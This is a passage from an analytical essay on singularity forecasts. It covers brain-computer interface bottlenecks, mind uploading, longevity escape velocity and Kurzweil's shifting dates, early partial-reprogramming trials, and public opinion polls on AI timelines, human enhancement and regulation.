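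A faster connection between brain and computer helps only if the connection is what slows people down. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while people think and act at about 10, whether they are typing, talking or playing video games. If that is right, a faster link would carry little more information, and they suggested that Musk could use a telephone instead. Their estimate covers deliberate behaviour, though, and a device might also pick up things people struggle to put into words, such as an imagined picture.

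The company Paradromics reports that its implant reached more than 200 bits per second, apparently in animal tests. This is good evidence that electrodes can record more than 10 bits per second, but it doesn't show that a person could deliberately send that much, because a computer can extract information the person isn't trying to communicate.

Faster input would also leave the rest of a person's work as slow as before. Suppose someone spends a share p of a task entering instructions, and a BCI makes that part s times faster. The whole task becomes faster by a factor of

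1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If a programmer spends 10 percent of her time instructing an AI and the rest reading its work and deciding what to do next, even an instantaneous brain-computer link would make her only 11 percent faster. As AI takes on longer tasks, the share of time people spend giving instructions will probably fall.

In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) expects that within a couple of years a headband will read vague thoughts and a model will turn them into instructions for AI agents while the user drinks coffee. This would be fast partly because the model would guess what the user wants. BrainGate's typing system also uses a language model to tidy up its output, but the typist can see the sentence and correct it. If half-formed thoughts go straight to a team of agents, the AI may in effect make the user's decisions for her.

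Kurzweil's version gets around the bottleneck by moving the extra thinking outside the skull. But if a merged person is a million times more intelligent, the biological brain supplies only about a millionth of the total. An AI without a brain attached would be almost as intelligent and wouldn't have to wait for neurons. Similarly, in chess, teams of people and computers once beat the best programs, until the programs became so strong that a human partner added almost nothing. This undercuts the claim that merging would keep people competitive with AI, though merged people might still enjoy richer lives.

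### Copying a mind

Some critics think even a successful merge would be a disaster. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the outcome Altman considers good would still mean human extinction, and The Nation (2026) interprets his merge as people integrating themselves into the digital world. Altman wrote that we would be the first species to design its own descendants, but his examples of merging were electrodes and chatbots, and he didn't mention uploading.

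Uploading would require a record of the brain detailed enough to reproduce how it works, and a program that behaves as the brain would. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the connections of a fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, using thin slices of a dead brain. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and Kurzweil wants to scan it while the person is alive. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what neurons do. Biologists published a map of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but that map alone still isn't enough to reproduce the worm's behaviour.

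A perfect copy of a person might not be the same person. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil accepts that if someone secretly copied him in his sleep, the copy would be somebody else, and he wouldn't agree to die just because it existed. He thinks gradual replacement is different, since people already survive the steady turnover of the material in their cells. The nanobot link matters so much to him because a mind that did more and more of its thinking in the cloud would move there without a sudden break. But cell turnover doesn't change how the brain works, so someone who would refuse to swap her whole brain for a computer in one operation could reasonably object to doing it over twenty years.

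## Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil, who is 78, doesn't expect people to be able to upload their minds before the early 2040s, so anyone who wants to try it has to live until then. His hopes for himself and his readers depend on longevity escape velocity, the state in which medicine adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. People would then grow older without getting closer, on average, to their deaths.

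Writers often credit the idea to David Gobel, who founded the Methuselah Foundation with Aubrey de Grey, but de Grey made the fullest early case for it. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) called it "actuarial escape velocity" and compared ageing to falling off a cliff with a jetpack, which only delays the landing unless it is strong enough to carry its wearer away from the ground.

### Repair instead of delay

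In 2004 several leading gerontologists were looking for drugs that imitate calorie restriction, a diet that makes rodents and many other animals live longer. They often predicted that such drugs could lengthen human life by 20 percent. De Grey expected much less, because he thought a long-lived species would gain only about as many extra years as a short-lived one. These drugs would slow the build-up of damage in the body, whereas he wanted to remove damage that was already there. His argument runs as follows:

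1. The body's normal chemistry has side effects that slowly damage cells and molecules. The damage that matters falls into seven categories, such as lost cells and waste that cells can't break down.
2. For each category, researchers can already foresee a treatment that would repair the damage or make it harmless.
3. The first treatments don't have to be complete. If they add 30 percent to healthy life, the people who get them gain about 20 years.
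4. Researchers use those 20 years to develop better treatments, and the same people live long enough to receive them.
5. If this continues, remaining life expectancy stops shrinking.

Someone slightly too old to benefit fully from the first treatments would spend the extra years frail and might die before the next ones arrived, while someone a little younger would never become frail. De Grey concluded that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

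The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that better treatments will keep arriving on time. De Grey defended it in Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* by pointing to the history of flight. He argued that people were wrong for centuries about how hard it was to fly, but once they had one aircraft, they could predict fairly well how to build better ones. An engineer can test a new aircraft in an afternoon, though, while a treatment meant to keep 90-year-olds alive until 120 would take decades to test fully and might have to address kinds of damage that appear only at ages nobody has reached. MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life* reports that the surgeon and medical historian Sherwin Nuland, who profiled de Grey for a magazine, found him brilliant but didn't believe his plan.

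De Grey proposed a good test. Researchers would take healthy mice from a long-lived strain, start treating them two-thirds of the way through their normal lives, and try to treble the time they had left. A mouse that would normally die at three would then live to five. He thought this was highly likely within ten years with funding of perhaps $100 million a year. His programme never received close to that much, and nobody had produced such mice by the end of 2014.

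Lack of money is now a weaker excuse for the field as a whole. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, cites industry estimates of about $8.5 billion invested in longevity in 2024, though little of it went to de Grey's approach. Hopewell also reports that de Grey now gives about even odds of reaching escape velocity by the mid-to-late 2030s. In a 2005 talk, published as *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, de Grey thought that getting from success in mice to success in people might take a couple of decades. If success in mice must still come first, his current date leaves much less time for the human stage.

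### The arithmetic

Suppose a woman has L years of remaining life expectancy, and medicine adds g years to it per calendar year. After t years she has used up t years and gained gt, so she has L − (1 − g)t left. This reaches zero when

t = L/(1 − g).

The table shows the results for someone who starts with 40 years.

| Years added per calendar year (g) | Years until life expectancy runs out |
|---|---|
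| 0 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 400 |
| 1 | never |

Raising g from 0 to 0.5 adds 40 years of life, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds another 320. Overestimating g therefore inflates a lifespan forecast much more when g is close to 1.

The formula is too simple because it treats life expectancy as a fixed supply of years. Life expectancy is an average, and people who outlive it still have some years left. The value of g also depends on age. Countries usually report life expectancy at birth, which rises when fewer babies die, but for a woman of 60, g depends on how quickly medicine is reducing the risks of death at 60 and above.

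The formula also leaves out deaths that have nothing to do with ageing. Gefen notes that Kurzweil accepts that accidents, violence and infections would still kill people. Fight Aging!'s *Where Does the 5000 Year Life Span Figure Come From?* compares ageless people to radioactive atoms, which have a half-life. With a constant one-in-1,000 risk of death each year, roughly what young adults in rich countries face now, half of any group would die within about 690 years. Survivors would have the same chance of living another 690.

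De Grey himself worked with death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. If medicine also cut the risk at every age by about 10 percent a year, a person's risk would stay roughly the same from one birthday to the next. After 50 years of such cuts, the risk at any given age would be about a two-hundredth of what it is today. The economists whose work de Grey was reviewing hadn't discussed falls of more than 2 percent a year.

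### Kurzweil's moving date

Kurzweil ended his 2001 essay with a section called "Plan to Stick Around". He wrote that medicine had added a few days a year to human life in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and "almost a half a year every year" by the time of writing. Thanks to genomics, drug design and the cloning of organs, he expected it to add "more than a year every year within ten years". He has since given several later dates:

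| Year of forecast | When escape velocity arrives | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | by 2011 | 10 |
| 2016 | around 2029 | 13 |
| 2024 | around 2030, for "the most diligent and informed people" | 6 |
| 2026 | around 2032 | 6 |

The 2024 forecast comes from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which Hopewell quotes, and the 2026 one comes from interviews. Over 25 years the predicted date has moved 21 years later, though most of that shift came before 2016. The claim has also become harder to check. In 2001 Kurzweil was writing about people in general, so national statistics could show that he was wrong. His claim now covers only the most diligent and informed people, and nobody publishes death rates for that group.

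His starting figure in 2001 was too high. American life expectancy was then rising by only about 0.2 years per year, and in longer-lived groups the gain was nearer 0.1. The worldwide figure was about 0.3, but much of that came from fewer early deaths in poorer countries, which is weak evidence of how long people can live with the best care. Someone with 40 years left would live another 50 years if life expectancy rose by 0.2 years per year, and another 80 if it rose by 0.5.

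Even Kurzweil's own figures imply a date well after 2011. In them, the annual gain in life expectancy rises about thirteenfold, from two weeks to half a year. If that took only a century, the gain doubled about every 27 years and would have reached a full year in about 2028. If the gain was really 0.2 years in 2001, the same trend would take until the 2060s. The rest of his optimism came from the medical revolutions he expected, because he thinks biology has become an information technology.

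It isn't clear that the gain was accelerating. Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, noted that the highest national life expectancy had risen by a steady three months a year for 150 years. This increase is linear, with g constant at 0.25.

### Slowing gains

Even that steady rise now seems to be slowing. In 2024 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues published a study in *Nature Aging* of eight of the world's longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Improvements in life expectancy there had slowed markedly since 1990, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* On average, 5.1 percent of girls and 1.8 percent of boys born recently in these places are expected to reach 100. Hong Kong had the highest shares, at 12.8 and 4.4 percent. The biologist William Mair points out, in the Harvard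 T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), that average life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 but maximum lifespan did not.

Progress gets harder because someone saved from one disease of old age soon faces the others. Olshansky estimates in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that a cure for cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy and a cure for heart disease about four and a half. Curing every fatal disease would raise life expectancy to about 90. His team calculated that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5 percent cut in death rates, and raising women's from 88 to 89 a 20.3 percent cut. The figure for men is very close to de Grey's 10 percent a year. Olshansky and de Grey broadly agree about how far death rates would have to fall, but disagree about whether medicine could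 cut them that fast.

A second study, by José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas, grouped people by year of birth and applied six forecasting methods to 23 rich countries. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025) reports that life expectancy rose by about five and a half months per birth year between the people born in 1900 and those born in 1938. For those born from 1939 to 2000, the researchers forecast a rise of only two and a half to three and a half months per birth year, with no birth year reaching an average of 100. Kurzweil's "almost a half a year" would have been about right for the earlier group, but they gained so much mainly because far fewer of them died as small children. Rich countries can't repeat that gain because their child mortality is already very low.

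Both studies in effect assume that medicine will keep working much as it does now. De Grey accepted the data in Olshansky's study but objected to its title, which calls radical life extension in this century implausible. He said the study gave no basis for ruling out a breakthrough against ageing itself. His criticism of the title is fair, but the study says its limits are not "brick walls", and Olshansky thinks medicine can modify ageing. He would rather researchers used that ability to extend healthy life than to pursue record lifespans.

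In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122. Austad says the 2024 study changes nothing, because both men always agreed that somebody could reach 150 only after a breakthrough in ageing research, probably by the middle of this century.

If Austad wins, it will show that medicine can extend life well beyond its present limits, but not that it has reached escape velocity. By the simplified formula, someone born in 2000 with a life expectancy of 80 would reach 150 if g averaged about 0.47, and an unusually lucky person could reach that age with a lower average.

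### The first trials in people

Partial reprogramming is the treatment that comes closest to the breakthrough de Grey wants. In the laboratory, biologists can turn an adult cell back into something like a stem cell by switching on four genes. In partial reprogramming, they try to stop early, so that an old cell regains some features of a young one but remains the same kind of cell. If the process goes too far, the cell could lose its function or become cancerous.

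The first human trial began in June 2026. According to Scientific American's *World-first*, the Boston company Life Biosciences is using three of the four genes to treat glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve and can cause blindness. In 2020, researchers restored some vision in mice this way. Doctors inject a virus carrying the genes into one eye. The antibiotic doxycycline switches the genes on, and they switch off when the patient stops taking it.

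In October the company announced its first results, which Park (2026) covered for TIME in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*. Three patients had received the lowest dose. By day 56, two showed signs of a better field of vision and none had reported a serious side effect, according to DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026). A safety board has approved tripling the dose for the next group, according to *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026) in the Chinese outlet 红星新闻.

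This is encouraging on safety but very weak evidence that the treatment works. Scores on visual field tests vary from day to day and often improve with practice. If each patient had a one-in-three chance of scoring better by chance alone, at least two of three patients would do so about a quarter of the time. DeepTech adds that researchers still need to find out whether the gains last once patients stop taking the antibiotic.

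Even complete success in the eye would leave whole-body rejuvenation a long way off. The company's chief scientific officer told Scientific American that it isn't working on that yet, but hopes to someday. The eye is also a relatively safe place to start. If reprogramming made one cell in ten billion cancerous, the roughly one million nerve cells that form an optic nerve would have a one-in-10,000 chance of including even one cancerous cell, while a whole body of about 30 trillion cells would have about 3,000. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose contributors include the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks, doubts that doctors could reverse ageing throughout the body without serious side effects.

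The best evidence on the other side comes from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes how silencing one gene nearly doubled the lifespan of worms, and how reprogramming has extended the remaining lives of aged animals. These experiments show that ageing isn't fixed, but they are a poor guide to how much, if at all, people would benefit, especially if de Grey is right that long-lived species gain proportionally less from some of these methods.

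Some companies are also looking for signs of slower ageing in trials of ordinary drugs. In the rentosertib trial for lung scarring, six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood, gave younger readings for treated patients. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, explains that this is hard to interpret because a serious lung disease can itself make a patient's blood look older. A drug that merely treats the disease could therefore produce younger readings without affecting ageing elsewhere in the body.

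### What would support the optimists

The optimists are right that past trends can't rule out a new kind of medicine, just as extrapolating the speed of horses wouldn't have predicted aircraft. But Kurzweil can't use this argument and also cite the growth of life expectancy since the eighteenth century as evidence for his forecast. If a breakthrough would make old trends irrelevant, we can't use them to predict when it will come, so the case for the forecast has to rest on experiments.

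De Grey's mice would be a good start, particularly if several independent laboratories got the same result. After that, a convincing trial in people might be easier than it sounds. A treatment that made 75-year-olds biologically ten years younger should cut their risk of death by about 60 percent. Suppose researchers gave it to 1,000 people whose normal risk of death was 3 percent a year, and gave a placebo to 1,000 similar people. After three years they would expect about 87 deaths in the placebo group and 34 in the treated group, a difference far too large to blame on chance. The result would be especially persuasive if deaths from cancer, heart disease and infections all fell together.

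Such a result would show that rejuvenation works once. Escape velocity would also require a second treatment to arrive before the benefits of the first ran out, and then a third. National statistics would show death rates among people in their seventies, eighties and nineties falling by about 10 percent every year. To meet Kurzweil's latest date, this would have to begin within six years. The first human trial of partial reprogramming will follow its patients for up to five years, according to Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People with Glaucoma*. Researchers could therefore still be checking the treatment's safety in a single eye in 2031.

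## What the public expects

Pollsters rarely ask people whether they believe in the singularity. They ask instead about parts of it, such as when machines will match people, whether AI will cure diseases, and who would accept a brain chip or want to live to 120. With AI, what people expect differs from what they want. About half of Americans expect expert-level AI within a couple of years, but most would rather companies held it back.

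### When machines will match people

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that someone would build "high-level machine intelligence" within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined this as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person today, and told respondents to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for people, such as serving on a jury. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report, gives median answers of 54 percent by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. Opinions varied widely, with the middle half of respondents putting the chance for 2028 between 30 and 70 percent.

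AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected advanced AI much later than the public did. They gave it an even chance by 2061, whereas the public's answers, combined in the same way, gave it an even chance by 2026. The researchers had answered a stricter question, about machines better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained such a large gap, partly because they had seen similar results in a 2017 pilot survey. But the pilot's question was about AI as intelligent as an average person, so it didn't test the stricter definition either.

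Toby Walsh found a smaller gap in a 2018 study. The AI experts he surveyed gave an even chance by 2061, and the non-experts by 2039. The non-experts had read a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

These comparisons are out of date, because researchers have since moved their own forecasts much earlier. The public's forecast was an even chance by 2026, and that year has arrived. Machines still can't do most manual jobs, but this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because it left an equal chance of a longer wait.

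The next major survey came within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report several waves of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. Between May and July 2023 they asked 1,099 American adults to guess "how many years from now" various kinds of AI would arrive. The median answer was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

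Those medians leave out everyone who answered "never", which makes the public look more confident than it was. The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, also did not define the terms for respondents. They expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although the two mean much the same thing. Many had presumably never heard of AGI and may have imagined something only a little better than ChatGPT.

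A later poll did explain its terms and got similar dates. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, which is a reason to treat its questions with some caution, though it has no obvious reason to favor these particular dates.

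In 2023, the typical guess was that AGI would arrive in 2025. By autumn 2025, about half of Americans expected expert-level AI by 2027, so the expected wait was still about two years. The samples and terms differ, which makes the comparison only suggestive, but people may say "two years" when they mean "soon".

Polls that offer calendar dates can produce later estimates for the arrival of human-level AI. The research company Public First found that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56 percent a year earlier. Public First reports that respondents in another of its polls expected human-level AGI, on average, between 2023 and 2029.

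### How the question changes the answer

The largest differences between estimates come from the form of the question. In the main AIMS survey of 2023, the median guess was that sentient AI, defined as AI that can have good and bad experiences, would arrive in five years. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers nearly the same idea, but asked some people to name the year by which there would be a 50 percent chance of such AI existing. The public's median answer was 2050, the same as AI researchers'. People asked for one number may give the first plausible date that comes to mind, while a question about probabilities makes them think about how they could be wrong.

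Survey results also depend on the answer options. Asked how long it would be until AI was sentient, 10 percent of AIMS respondents chose "never" over entering a number of years or saying that AI was already sentient. In the same survey, 24 percent said no when asked whether AI could ever be sentient, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as the options.

Swedes seem far more sceptical than Americans about human-level AI, but much of the difference may come from how the survey questions were worded. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 Swedish adults from a random sample of 4,046 between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when.

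| Development | Expect it at some point | Expect it within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 57% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 40.9% | 28% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 28% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 10% |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as people | 28.4% | 13% |

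More Swedish respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every human job. At least one in twenty expected the first but not the second. The true share is probably higher, because that minimum assumes that everyone who expected the second also expected the first.

People may answer this way because a machine could outwit every government and still be a poor nurse or priest, and because the phrase "all types of jobs" makes them think of exceptions. Specialists' answers are similarly uneven. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be nearly 70 years later.

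Americans gave even stranger combinations of answers in a poll of 1,770 adults from October 23 to 27, 2025. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". Yet 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it, so at least 24 percent must have called both likely. These people need not be confused, since someone who is unsure might reasonably call two incompatible futures "somewhat likely". But neither figure alone shows what Americans believe.

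Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 71 percent supported government regulation that slows down AI. When the pollsters asked instead about opposing such regulation, 37 percent said they did, for a total of 108 percent.

The same problem affects the most alarming numbers. In the October 2025 poll, 53 percent of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity. In 2018, only 12 percent told Zhang and Dafoe that high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction. People have certainly become more worried, but the 2018 respondents had to choose one outcome from a range between extremely good and extremely bad, while those in 2025 could call as many futures likely as they wanted.

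### Longer lives and better brains

Fewer polls cover human enhancement than AI, and most of the good ones come from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington. In 2013 it surveyed about 2,000 American adults on medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Of those surveyed, 38 percent said they would want the treatments and 56 percent said they wouldn't. About a quarter thought the average American would live that long by 2050, which would still fall well short of longevity escape velocity.

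Pew Research Center returned to the subject in November 2021 with a survey of more than 10,000 adults. *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that 41 percent would be excited about techniques that let the average person live decades longer, 29 percent would be concerned, and 30 percent would be equally excited and concerned. These responses look more favorable than those from 2013, but they don't show that Americans changed their minds. A person can be excited that a treatment exists without wanting to take it, and "decades longer" may sound less extreme than living to 120.

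Preventing disease was much more popular. Two-thirds were excited about changes to human abilities that would prevent serious diseases, and only 11 percent were concerned. But when Pew asked about a specific method, editing an embryo's genes to greatly reduce a baby's risk of disease, 49 percent said they wouldn't want it for their own baby.

The effect of naming the method is even clearer with brain chips. In the 2021 survey, 47 percent of Americans were excited about techniques that would let some people "far more quickly and accurately process information". When Pew asked about getting the same benefit from a surgically implanted chip, only 20 percent wanted one and 78 percent didn't. The questions aren't quite parallel, because only the second was about the respondents themselves, but surgery seems to put many people off.

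Five years earlier, Pew had asked 4,726 adults, according to Digital Trends, about chips that would make healthy people much better able to concentrate and process information. Sixty-nine percent were worried and 34 percent were enthusiastic, and some were both. About two-thirds said they wouldn't want a chip themselves. The wording changed slightly between the surveys, so the rise from two-thirds to 78 percent is uncertain, but acceptance clearly didn't grow.

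People draw the line between treatment and enhancement much as ethicists do. In 2021, according to Pew Research Center, the shares in favour of and against different uses of brain chips were:

| Use of the chip | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Help paralysed people move | 77% | 8% |
| Turn thoughts into text | 32% | 34% |
| Search the internet by thought | 25% | 42% |

Searching the internet by thought is the closest of these to the merger that Kurzweil wants. Some of the resistance might fade with better technology, since 53 percent said chips for enhancement would be more acceptable without surgery, and 59 percent if people could turn the effects on and off. But 63 percent thought such chips would be "meddling with nature" and would cross a line, an objection that a gentler procedure might not remove. Six in ten also thought that most people would feel pressure to get an implant if they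 became widespread.

Later surveys found similar views but asked vaguer questions. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 71 percent supported a global ban on "AI-enhanced humans" and 72 percent a ban on "robot-human hybrids", while 59 percent opposed uploading minds to computers. The Sentience Institute didn't define these terms, so somebody with an AI-powered hearing aid could count as an AI-enhanced human, but respondents were presumably thinking of film cyborgs. Few would want to ban the chips for paralysed people that 77 percent had favoured two years earlier.

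Pew did its fieldwork more than two years before Neuralink put an implant in its first patient, so opinions may have shifted since. The closest recent evidence is about much milder technology. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked whether people would ever consider wearing an AI "companion" device, such as a necklace, that answers questions by text message. Only 16 percent said they would or already had, and 52 percent said "definitely not". Altman's mildest version of the merge is close friendship with a chatbot, and 6 percent of Americans thought they could form a deep emotional bond with one.

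Many Americans also suspect that AI will weaken human abilities. Among people who had used chatbots, 16 percent felt that chatbots made them smarter, 18 percent dumber and 30 percent a bit of both. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults that June and found that about half expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively and to form meaningful relationships. In Elon University's *Poll*, more Americans expected AI to harm than to improve each of 12 human capacities over the next ten years.

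### Attitudes harden in 2026

In 2018 Americans had no settled view on whether anyone should build human-level AI. Zhang and Dafoe found that 31 percent supported it and 27 percent opposed it, while most of the rest were neutral. By mid-2023, 63 percent of respondents to the AIMS survey supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64 percent said developers should not build superhuman AI until they could prove it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Public First found that only 23 percent thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and that 44 percent hadn't known leading AI companies were trying to create one.

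Part of this shift is due to wording, since a question about a ban leaves less room for indifference. The best evidence of a real change comes from pollsters who repeated their own questions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23. Fifty-five percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. Only 30 percent of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, though that was up from 21 percent.

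Gallup (2026) found a less dramatic result, with 39 percent of Americans saying AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025 but no higher than the 40 percent in 2023. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, which probably explains much of the difference. Because 2025 was a low point, comparisons with that year alone also exaggerate the longer trend.

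The polls agree more closely on jobs. From May 13 to 15, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI would increase, decrease or have no effect on the number of jobs in the United States. Sixty-five percent said it would decrease the number, and 18 percent said it would increase it.

The public is more optimistic about AI's effect on medicine than about its effect overall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,330 adult citizens. Only 17 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next ten years, while 42 percent expected a negative one. But 57 percent expected a positive impact on medical research and discoveries. In Sweden, most people in the most worried group expected mass unemployment and uncontrollable superintelligence, but 81 percent of that group also expected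 medical breakthroughs.

This optimism applies more to discoveries than to care. When Quinnipiac asked about health care in general, 45 percent expected AI to do more harm than good and 43 percent expected the reverse. Even if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a person at reading medical scans, 81 percent would still want a human involved, and 3 percent would rely on the AI alone.

Questions about the pace of AI also need care, because "faster than I expected" doesn't mean the same thing as "too fast." In March 2026, 51 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8 percent said slower. In May, 71 percent told another pollster that it was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 49 percent said it was too fast.

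The surprise at how fast AI is advancing is hard to reconcile with the earlier forecasts. If the typical American had really expected AGI by 2025, the progress made by March 2026 should not have seemed fast, unless they thought AGI had already arrived. The AIMS answers were probably quick guesses about an unfamiliar term rather than considered expectations.

Most people also do not think AI has already surpassed humans. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) reports a July poll of 1,110 adult citizens. On tasks requiring factual knowledge, 44 percent rated AI better than humans and 18 percent rated it worse. On complex reasoning, 33 percent rated it better and 28 percent worse, while on creativity more people rated it worse than better. Heavy users of AI rated it more highly on all three. In a YouGov (2026) poll a few weeks earlier, 14 percent of Americans aged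 45 and over said AI was better than humans at thinking and reasoning, and 47 percent said it was worse.

### How much of the package people accept

Futurists such as Kurzweil present early human-level AI, medical progress, a merger with machines and much longer lives as parts of one process. Most people accept only some of these parts. They expect and want the medical progress more than the rest, but someone can expect "major medical breakthroughs" without expecting longevity escape velocity. The only direct question about much longer lives was asked in 2013. Few respondents expected them by mid-century, and a majority didn't want them for themselves.

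Many people predict that human-level AI will arrive early, but the belief is shallow. When a pollster asks for a number of years, roughly half of Americans give a date no later than Kurzweil's 2029, but 72 percent of Swedes said that machines would never do every job as well as people. Human-level AI is also unpopular as a goal in the United States. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Sixty-six percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59 percent agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. At least a quarter of respondents must have agreed with both statements, a position close to accepting the futurists' forecast while rejecting their enthusiasm.

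Merging humans with AI is the least popular part of the singularity. Pollsters have mostly asked whether people want it, so nobody knows how many expect it. Many Americans share Musk's and Altman's fear of losing control to AI, but they prefer regulation to merging with it. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 74 percent said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI.

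## Did futurist writing shape these expectations?

Much of what the public expects from AI and medicine resembles what futurist authors have been writing for decades. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) traces recent talk of an "AI Singularity" to Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. He says they "prepared the way" by putting the idea into public discussion for years, while nobody spread the opposite case as widely. He gives no evidence that their readers changed their minds. He also puts Kurzweil's singularity at around 2030 instead of 2045, which suggests that even well-informed people pick up these forecasts imprecisely.

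### What a causal claim needs

Futurist writing shaped an expectation if people met the ideas, changed their minds afterwards, and would not have done so otherwise. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because the same people watch science fiction, hear company leaders on the news and use chatbots. Comparing readers with non-readers doesn't settle it either. Someone who buys a book about the singularity probably found the idea plausible already, so

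gap between readers and non-readers = effect of reading + gap that already existed.

An experiment that assigns the reading at random removes the second term, on average. Without such an experiment, the best clues are the timing of a change and the details of what people believe.

Those details make it somewhat less likely that Kurzweil's books were the main source. Someone who learned about human-level AI from Kurzweil should expect it in 2029, but in 2023 the typical American guess was that AGI was only two years away. That guess seems to reflect a vague sense that AGI is coming soon more than a date remembered from a book, though that sense could still have come indirectly from Kurzweil.

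Science fiction is the oldest rival explanation for these expectations. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, specialists mostly traced the dominant stories about AI to Hollywood and novelists, though one also mentioned books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom. *Great Expectations?*, a study of attitudes to robots, notes that common fears, such as being replaced or losing control, match typical film plots. Some of Kurzweil's ideas also appeared in fiction first. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) points out that William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer* and several films had imagined a networked society before Kurzweil's first book.

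People also learn from the technology itself. *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots* suggests that meeting robots, or hearing about other people's encounters with them, could bring attitudes closer to reality. ChatGPT gave a huge number of people this kind of contact with AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) says the simplest explanation for the recent surge in concern is that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, and that fears about where this would lead followed.

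Some of these rival causes may also spread futurist ideas. If Musk repeats something he read in a futurist book, his listeners get it indirectly from the book. A study that treated company leaders only as a competing cause would miss that part of the book's influence.

### Reading the books

When pollsters asked in 2025, about half of Americans expected expert-level AI within two years. Direct reading of futurist books can explain only a small part of that. Even if 5 percent of American adults (about 13 million people, far more than most bestsellers reach) had read Kurzweil and all of them had switched from doubt to belief, the share of believers would have risen by only 5 points.

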